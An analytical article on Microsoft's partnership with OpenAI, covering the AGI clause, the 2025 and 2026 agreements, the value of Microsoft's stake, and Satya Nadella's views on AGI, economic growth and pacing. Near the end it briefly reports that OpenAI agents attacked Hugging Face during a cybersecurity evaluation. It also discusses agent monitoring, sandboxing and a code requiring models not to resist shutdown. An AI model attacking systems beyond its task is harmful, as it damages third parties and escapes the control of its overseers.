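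The finding that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 helped Microsoft in a separate case. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that under British law, a merger occurs when a company gains control of another or moves up a level of control, from "material influence" to effective control and then to legal control. Microsoft already had material influence, so the CMA asked whether it had since moved up a level. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records the decision in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

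The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid a merger review. American law requires companies to report large acquisitions before completing them, but not job offers or non-exclusive licences. The commission does not appear to have brought a case over the deal or announced an end to the inquiry.

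### Microsoft's own models

The new division took about a year and a half to produce a large model of its own. In its 2025 annual report, Microsoft presented MAI-1 preview as its first foundation model (a large general-purpose model) "trained end-to-end in-house", along with models for speech and images. The claim that it was the first is doubtful, because the CMA had noted that Microsoft developed a large language model, Turing-NLG, years earlier.

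Until October 2025, Microsoft was not free to pursue AGI independently under its agreement with OpenAI. Nine days after a new agreement lifted this restriction, Suleyman launched a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability but remains under human control. He told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft AI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year. He called the new position "best-of-both", because Microsoft could build its own systems and still work closely with OpenAI.

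Suleyman presented the team as more careful than its competitors but did not rule out riskier methods. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he expected gains from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help improve themselves. "We are also pursuing RSI, and we should", he said, while acknowledging that balancing this with safety was difficult.

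In March 2026 Nadella took Copilot away from Suleyman and put Jacob Andreou in charge of it for both consumers and businesses, reporting to Nadella, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. Suleyman was to concentrate on building models over the next five years. He may have wanted this job, but it differed from the one that had justified the Inflection deal. The CMA had concluded in 2024 that much of the deal's value lay in letting the team continue its work on consumer products.

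Suleyman still runs Microsoft AI. Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, joined in March 2026 to work under him and now leads the superintelligence team. By mid-2026 the division had released seven new models for reasoning, coding, transcription, voice and images, which Suleyman discussed in an interview reported in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Much of the team's work is on specialised systems. It is building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, using the clinic's data, and Farhadi argues that a narrow model can match a larger one at a fraction of the cost. When GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) asked him about AGI, Farhadi answered, "I don't understand what that means."

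On 7 December 2026 Suleyman estimated that Microsoft was two or three months behind the best models. Lichtenberg's *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (2026) quotes him as saying that Microsoft stayed there "deliberately" because being at the very front costs so much. The cost is real, but a company that had tried and failed to catch up would have the same gap. Microsoft's staff also had reason to doubt that its models were ready to replace OpenAI's, because an executive told them that summer to use OpenAI's model by default, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*.

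### The AGI clause

From the start, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The programmer Simon Willison traces this exclusion through the companies' announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In July 2019 OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Its charter used the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems", and OpenAI later explained on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when it had built such a system. After that, Microsoft could keep using the earlier models, but they would soon be worth much less.

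The exception was meant to keep one company from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone. It also exposed Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to an unusual risk, because OpenAI's board could free the company from Microsoft's claims by deciding that the charter's definition of AGI had been met. The charter has no test for what counts as "most" economically valuable work or as "highly" autonomous.

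The 2023 contract added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would pass only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to a summary, quoted by Willison, of a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave investors. By most press accounts, OpenAI's board still made the initial decision on whether it had reached AGI, but Microsoft could contest a claim to have passed the profit test.

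That suited Microsoft, which would lose its rights under this test only once OpenAI had systems capable of paying it back many times over. But the test was a poor measure of AGI. A company might earn $100 billion from advertising with a chatbot that could not do most jobs. Competition might also push prices so low that a system that could do most jobs never earned that much. And because the test concerned what the systems were able to earn, someone would still have had to forecast their earnings.

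### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI wanted to convert its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose. Microsoft could have vetoed the change, but agreed to it on 28 October 2025 as part of a wider settlement whose terms OpenAI (2025) published.

Microsoft received about 27% of the new corporation, a stake the companies valued at about $135 billion. It would have held 32.5% if OpenAI's recent funding rounds had not brought in other shareholders. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity.

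The agreement also set different time limits for two kinds of intellectual property:

- **Models and products.** Microsoft could use these through 2032, including any that OpenAI built after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- **Research.** This meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, along with models intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to it would end in 2030, or earlier if AGI arrived first. They did not include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning models, which Microsoft kept separately.

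Press accounts often mix up the dates. Fortune, for example, said Microsoft was seeking access to OpenAI's best models through 2030, which is the limit for research. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* applied the 2032 date to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its sales. In the companies' text, those payments had no fixed end date and would continue until AGI.

OpenAI's board could no longer decide by itself that the company had reached AGI, because a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. This was a useful protection for Nadella, who had publicly dismissed such declarations earlier that year. Microsoft also had less to lose than before. If the panel had agreed with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but it would have kept access to the models.

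Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay under a limit on computing power, which the companies set far above what the leading models of the time required. OpenAI could now release some models for anyone to download, develop products with other companies and keep its planned consumer devices out of Microsoft's licence. But most outside developers could still build OpenAI's models into their own software only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

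### The agreement of April 2026

That exclusivity lasted six months. Under terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, including Amazon. In 2018, Nadella's executives had feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. New products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now have one as well.

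Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. That is the natural reading for the payments and for the licence to models, which now has a fixed end date. The companies did not mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether those could still end early if OpenAI reached AGI.

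OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. This may prove valuable to Microsoft if Suleyman, its head of AI, is right to expect models to outperform people at "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks" by 2028 at the latest. That is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and under the October terms an expert panel that shared his view could have ended the payments two years before 2030.

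OpenAI got the cap in exchange. The companies have not published the amount, but press reports put it at $38 billion, and Sacra gives the share of revenue as 20%. OpenAI would therefore reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue:

$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

According to Sacra, OpenAI had projected revenue-share payments of more than $13 billion across 2026 and 2027, mostly to Microsoft. At 20%, that implies sales of roughly $65 billion, or more than $32 billion a year. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would need another $125 billion of sales over the following three years to reach it, or about $42 billion a year. Unless its growth slows sharply, OpenAI will probably finish paying before the end of 2030, and Microsoft will then benefit from further sales only as a shareholder and supplier.

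### What the stake is worth

The $135 billion figure comes from a valuation of OpenAI at $500 billion, the price investors had paid for employees' shares that October. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, so on paper it had made roughly ten times its money:

27% × $500 billion = $135 billion

$135 billion ÷ $13 billion ≈ 10.4

The multiple is closer to 12 if one counts only the $11.6 billion that Microsoft had paid in by 30 September 2025, a figure from Heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI*. The accounting writer Francine McKenna noted that Microsoft had not disclosed meaningful details of the stake's value before October 2025.

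Microsoft's accounts give a less flattering picture because they use the equity method, which records Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profit or loss each quarter instead of following the price investors pay. OpenAI lost up to $12.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, by Heise's estimate. When new investors buy in at a high price, Microsoft's percentage falls but it can record a gain. Such gains are the main reason it reported a net gain of $5.9 billion on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026, after a $2.7 billion loss in the same period a year earlier. Neither the equity method nor the investors' price shows what Microsoft would get if it tried to sell such a large holding.

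Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI on 31 March 2026 and had paid in $11.8 billion, according to a bubbles.town account of its quarterly filing. Its stake was slightly larger than the nonprofit's after the reorganisation, so it was probably also worth at least $200 billion by the time of the Musk trial.

OpenAI got more freedom from the two agreements than Microsoft did. It can now raise money as an ordinary company and sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position, which had been its main advantage over Amazon and Google. But it has secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032 and can build its own in the meantime, which partly addresses the worry about IBM that Nadella expressed in 2022.

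But Microsoft has become more financially dependent on OpenAI. It booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which The Next Web describes as most of Microsoft's AI business. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the figure was $10 billion in the following quarter alone, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising. Hood was right to expect the main gains to come from Azure, but Microsoft now needs OpenAI to keep finding enough money to pay its Azure bill.

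## What Nadella says about AGI

While OpenAI could still cut Microsoft off from its newest technology by declaring that it had reached AGI, Nadella argued publicly that such declarations meant nothing. He explained why in February 2025 in *Satya Nadella*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had asked what Microsoft would do with all its AI if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold in four years.

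### "Benchmark hacking"

Nadella answered that economic growth had to come first. People were comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, so he wanted to see growth to match. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me", he said. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and hacking one means raising a model's score without making the model more useful. His real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". He repeated in March 2025 that global growth was the measure of AI's success, according to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision*, a record of his talk to the Seattle venture capital firm.

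Nadella was imprecise with the figures. Before settling on 10% for the world, he also mentioned 7% and, after inflation, 5% for rich countries. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% annual growth and in about fourteen at 5%. He also said that rich countries were growing at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the 2% usually quoted is already adjusted for inflation. Economic historians generally put Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution, the event he named, at 1% to 2% a year, much slower than the growth he was asking for.

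Patel took the 10% seriously and applied it to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion:

10% × $100 trillion = $10 trillion a year

If that was coming, he asked, why was Microsoft spending $80 billion on data centres and not $800 billion? (His sum is a little generous. The world economy already grows by about 3% a year, so AI would be adding closer to $7 trillion.)

Nadella agreed with the logic but said that supply and demand had to meet at some point. He watched Microsoft's revenue from inference, which means running finished models for customers, to check that earlier spending was producing sales. Patel thought this seemed inconsistent with Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, when there was no product to sell, and pointed out that railway builders hadn't waited for ticket revenue. "There was a lot of money lost", Nadella replied. He wanted data centres that could serve customers as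 well as train the next model. He also expected other companies to build too much, and looked forward to renting their capacity in 2027 and 2028 as prices fell.

Someone who expected 10% growth within a few years would expect computing power to be scarce in 2028, not cheap. Nadella's spending plans therefore suggest that he used 10% as a standard for judging other people's claims and didn't expect the world economy to reach it soon.

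### What would hold AI back

Patel asked how quickly large companies would adopt capable AI. Nadella expected adoption to be slow because they would have to change how they operate. He recalled that when a multinational forecast its sales, offices used to send faxes, someone compiled them into a memo, and the forecast arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. The whole process changed when people began emailing a spreadsheet. He expected AI to require the same kind of redesign across sales, finance and supply chains, and compared that change to the years manufacturers spent adopting lean production.

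He also doubted that one company would take the whole market. When he was building Azure, investors told him that Amazon had already won, but corporate customers wanted more than one supplier. He expected them to want the same with AI models, and thought that free, open-source models would limit what the makers of closed ones could do. He also thought governments would not "sit around" if the technology proved as powerful as people claimed. He saw consumer products as different, and gave ChatGPT as an example of an early lead that had lasted.

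Nadella thought the law was the biggest limit. Only people and companies can own property and be liable for harm, so someone has to be responsible for whatever an AI system does. He said a runaway AI "may be a real problem", but the courts would be a problem sooner, because no society would let a person escape blame by saying "AI did that". Patel objected that some country might have more permissive laws. Nadella replied that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states, which is a weak answer, since a country could permit risky AI without being a rogue state.

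On safety, Patel reminded Nadella of Sydney and asked what he would want before letting an AI agent work inside a large company for weeks. Nadella wanted monitoring, an environment that the agent could not leave, and special caution before giving AI a physical body. Patel pointed out that agents could already search the web. Nadella said that a company could still control where an agent's code ran and whether it kept running after the task.

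Patel finally asked whether there would ever be a system that could do anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella said he had "a problem with the definitions". AI might take over sorting his email, but then he would have new work reviewing the drafts it picked out. And if AI learned to do that as well, "there will be a third thing". Patel compared this to horses, which people stopped using once cars were good enough at nearly everything horses did. Nadella's argument works only if people remain better than AI at each new task for some time after it appears, but AGI, as most people define it, could learn the new task too.

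### How good a test is growth?

Economic growth is a more independent test of AGI than a company's announcement. Government statisticians measure output, so a laboratory that wants to impress investors can't inflate the figure.

But growth is a slow test. If businesses take years to reorganise around AI, as Nadella's own account of how companies change suggests, a system could match people at most tasks long before growth rose. Growth also has other causes. China's economy grew at close to 10% a year for three decades without AI. Patel also argued that 10% growth probably requires something like AGI, because the extra output is so large compared with total human wages, which he put at about $60 trillion. If he is right, the growth Nadella described would be a result of AGI rather than an alternative to it.

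The results of late 2026 show how far AI capability can advance without a comparable rise in economic growth. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The maintainers of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour worked was up 2.1% on the year. That was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

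The 4.3% figure is not far short of the 5% that Nadella wanted for rich countries, but it covers only one quarter in one country. Axios attributed the government's upward revision partly to business investment driven by the AI build-out. Nadella had said in 2025 that growth "can't just be supply-side". Data centres count towards output when companies build them, whether or not they are put to good use, so AI companies can raise his benchmark simply by spending. Productivity, which is harder to inflate this way, was unremarkable.

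None of this diminishes the proof, because a theorem adds almost nothing to output and this one came after the quarter had ended. Growth is a reasonable test of whether AI has transformed the economy, but it is a poor measure of what AI can do. It is an even worse warning of danger, because a model could be capable of a serious cyberattack while growth stayed at 2%.

Nadella also had a financial reason to be sceptical when he made this argument in 2025. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft stood to lose from an early declaration of AGI, and a test that required 10% growth in the world economy would have delayed one for a very long time. The best evidence that he meant it is that he was still judging AI by its economic results in December 2026, after the contract of April 2026 had removed most of that risk. By then, however, he had other commercial reasons to make the argument.

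### Jagged intelligence

The earliest dated record of Nadella talking about "jagged intelligence" appears to be his interview with TBPN, a live technology talk show, on 28 October 2025, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new agreement. The phrase describes models that are excellent at some hard tasks and fail at some easy ones. TBPN Digest's summary, *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), reports that he credited the phrase to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and said that he and Altman agreed the term AGI had become "nonsensical".

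He wanted "broad intelligence" before anyone worried about the general kind. In the TBPN interview he measured progress towards it in "nines". A system with two nines works 99% of the time, one with three nines 99.9%, and so on. The difference sounds small but grows quickly over a long job. If a job has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish the whole job without a mistake only 37% of the time:

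0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The figure rises to 90% with three nines and 99% with four, assuming that mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. Nadella thought each extra nine might come slowly, even while scores on the headline tests were rising fast.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this account better than it might seem to. Lean checked every line, so the finished proof could not contain a mistake, whereas most office work has no such checker.

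When Nadella spoke to Dwarkesh Patel again in November 2025, Patel asked about continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a person does, which models still lacked. Patel imagined many copies of one model working throughout the economy and pooling what they learned. Nadella agreed that a single model that saw all the data and learned continuously would be "game set match", but he didn't expect that to happen. He said programmers were already using several models, much as companies use several kinds of database, and he expected any advantage from continual learning to stay within particular industries, regions or types of customer.

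*Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes these answers at length and concludes that Nadella did not expect AGI soon. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people are general intelligences too and that nobody would want to fill every job with copies of one clever person. The commenter's reading of this passage is better, because Nadella was denying that one model would do everything, which is consistent with a world with several AGIs.

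Asked about AI laboratories' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028, Nadella said that companies trying to raise money "have to put some numbers out there". He distrusted these forecasts and the laboratories' AGI milestones for the same reason.

### From many winners to one firm

In the same interview, Nadella warned of a "winner's curse" for the companies that build the best models. According to the summary in Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"*, he thinks the platform, not the model, would capture the value. Microsoft's platform, Azure, can run many companies' models, so a market with several winners suits Microsoft well.

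During 2026 he began to sound less sure that such a market would last. In June he warned that a few dominant AI models could "hollow out entire industries", and compared the moment to the early years of globalisation, as Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*. He feared that companies would give their specialist knowledge to a model that could then do without them. As a remedy, he proposed in a talk at Stanford that year that companies build their own tests and training environments from their own records, and use them to improve whichever models they chose. 许 adds in *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路* that Microsoft was turning its Office subscription service into a product that does this for customers.

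Nadella made his strongest remarks about AGI in November 2026, at a press roundtable during Microsoft's Ignite conference. *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes The Verge's report, says he accepted the label "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything, only in the sense of asking how an economy and its politics would be organised around AGI. He said that if one model learned everything it saw, it could become a healthcare company or a bank, or "take over the government". If only one firm were left, he said, "it's over, right? For all of us." He didn't think anyone could win a democratic election in an economy with "only capital" and no labour.

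Nadella had already told Patel in February 2025 that a stable democracy needs a return on labour as well as on capital. But he had also asked why anyone was worried that all cognitive labour would go away, and had been confident that new work would always appear. By November 2026 he was asking what people would be for inside a company if "all of human capital collapses into token capital", meaning if AI could do what the staff know how to do. This is the largest change in his views. He was describing what would follow if one model won, not predicting that it would happen, but he now treated the possibility as a serious worry.

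Nadella was answering a question about Anthropic, which had just released office products that compete with Microsoft's. He told the reporters that it was "narrow" to see the matter as a contest between technology firms. But it was also such a contest, and his preferred outcome, in which customers spread their work over many models and keep control of their own data, is also the one in which they keep paying Microsoft.

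Asked at the same roundtable whether models like Claude are conscious, Nadella said, "I don't think so". He agreed with Suleyman that companies should not give models rights or treat them as though they might have moral status, as Anthropic does on principle. But he was milder about it than Suleyman, calling it "a good debate" on which he was not dogmatic. In his 2017 book, he had written that "we're birthing a new species". When Patel read the line back to him in 2025, he said that AI would have to earn people's trust before anyone made such a big claim.

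### Pacing and human control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. According to 虎嗅网's *2026年9月AI巨头呼吁为前沿AI发展减速 微软发布《Humanist AI Code of Conduct》* (2026), his two main reasons were that AI was helping to build more powerful AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him before Nadella did, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate* (2026) noted.

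Nadella replied on 13 September that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and was under human control. He supported "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside AI companies. He also wanted more than a handful of companies to have a say in the rules, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. The next day he told Microsoft's staff that as the risks rose, people should take as long as they needed, because otherwise they would lose their licence to operate. IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026) reports that he compared pacing to the testing any company does before a release.

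Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models that same day. Under the code, people must always be able to interrupt, correct or shut down a model, and the model must not resist these actions or widen its own goals. Microsoft also wrote that it would give up some generality and autonomy to keep its systems under control.

Much of this matches what Nadella told Patel in 2025, when he said that society would withdraw its permission from anyone who released something harmful. He had not allowed for harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR described in August 2026, and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone. Product liability rules apply too late to address this kind of harm.

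By October he was openly worried about alignment, which means getting a model to do reliably what people intend. He told Semafor that scaling, or improving models by giving them more data and computing power, had worked far better than he imagined in 2018, but that "alignment seems elusive". *Microsoft CEO defends 'superintelligence' term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports that he compared powerful models to employees who have access to secrets and might misuse that access, and that he recommended controls outside the model. Asked about the US government's decision to rename AI "super intelligence", he said it was "as good a name as anything".

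虎嗅网 called Microsoft's stance both a safety position and a business strategy, and that seems right. Microsoft sells the outside controls that Nadella recommends, including a product called Agent 365. A slower race would also hurt Microsoft less than the leaders, since its own models trail theirs. But keeping the commitment would constrain Microsoft too, because Suleyman's team was already pursuing self-improving AI, one of the developments that worried Amodei. Nadella did not make clear in September whether that work would change.

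### "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence"

On 6 December 2026 Nadella returned to the economic argument in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay on his own site that separates building intelligence from building things with it (Nadella, 2026). He called the debate over pacing "the right debate to have" but focused on the second frontier. He described intelligence as "an input to economic growth, not a measure of it".

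Nadella borrowed his method from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that a buyer should keep looking for a better price only while the expected saving is worth the cost of another search. Applying this to AI, he says a company should pay for a more capable model only if the improvement is worth more than the extra cost.

Suppose a small model handles an insurance claim correctly 97% of the time for 1 cent, and a leading model manages 99% for 20 cents. The better model costs 19 cents more and prevents two mistakes in every hundred claims, so it pays for itself only if a mistake costs more than $9.50:

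$0.19 ÷ 0.02 = $9.50

Nadella recommends starting with the best model to learn what a good result looks like, writing tests based on that result, and then looking for the cheapest system that passes them. He says difficult cases should go to leading models and routine ones to smaller models, or to simple programs that choose from a fixed list of options. His main example is Unilever, which worked with Microsoft on a system for processing trade claims. It began with a leading model, collected data on how the work was done, and used the data to tune open models until they did about as well on the same test "at a fraction of the cost", though he doesn't give the figures.

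Nadella wrote in an essay that models are "already plenty capable" for much everyday office work, and that automating a routine process doesn't require one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. He added that a very capable but poorly aligned model might even make things worse by adding a security risk. He concluded that the winners will be the companies that get the most value from intelligence rather than those that use the most of it, according to 凤凰网's translation of the essay, *纳德拉：AI竞争的下半场，赢家不是用AI最多的企业* (2026).

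Nadella is surely right about trade claims, which don't get harder every time a lab releases a better model. But he chose tasks that companies already know how to do. In 2025 he told Patel that he hoped to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25 years, and a small model tuned on old paperwork won't do that. If most of AI's economic value comes from new discoveries, the most capable models will matter much more than the essay suggests.

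Nadella's underlying view has hardly changed since February 2025. He still thinks that what AI can do matters less than what people get out of it, and that the gains depend on companies changing how they work. His 2025 test was for the whole world economy, and no manager could act on it. In 2026 he narrowed it to a single task, which a company can test in an afternoon.

It is also much closer to a sales pitch. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found the argument strong but convenient for the company that sells Copilot. The essay's other main example, a coding tool that combines several models, is a Microsoft product too, and Microsoft, whose own models trail the best, has an obvious reason to tell customers that they don't need the best. But the advice could also hurt Microsoft as a large shareholder in OpenAI, because a customer who does what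 Unilever did moves routine work from leading models like OpenAI's to open ones that anyone can download. Microsoft can still rent out the computers that run the open models.
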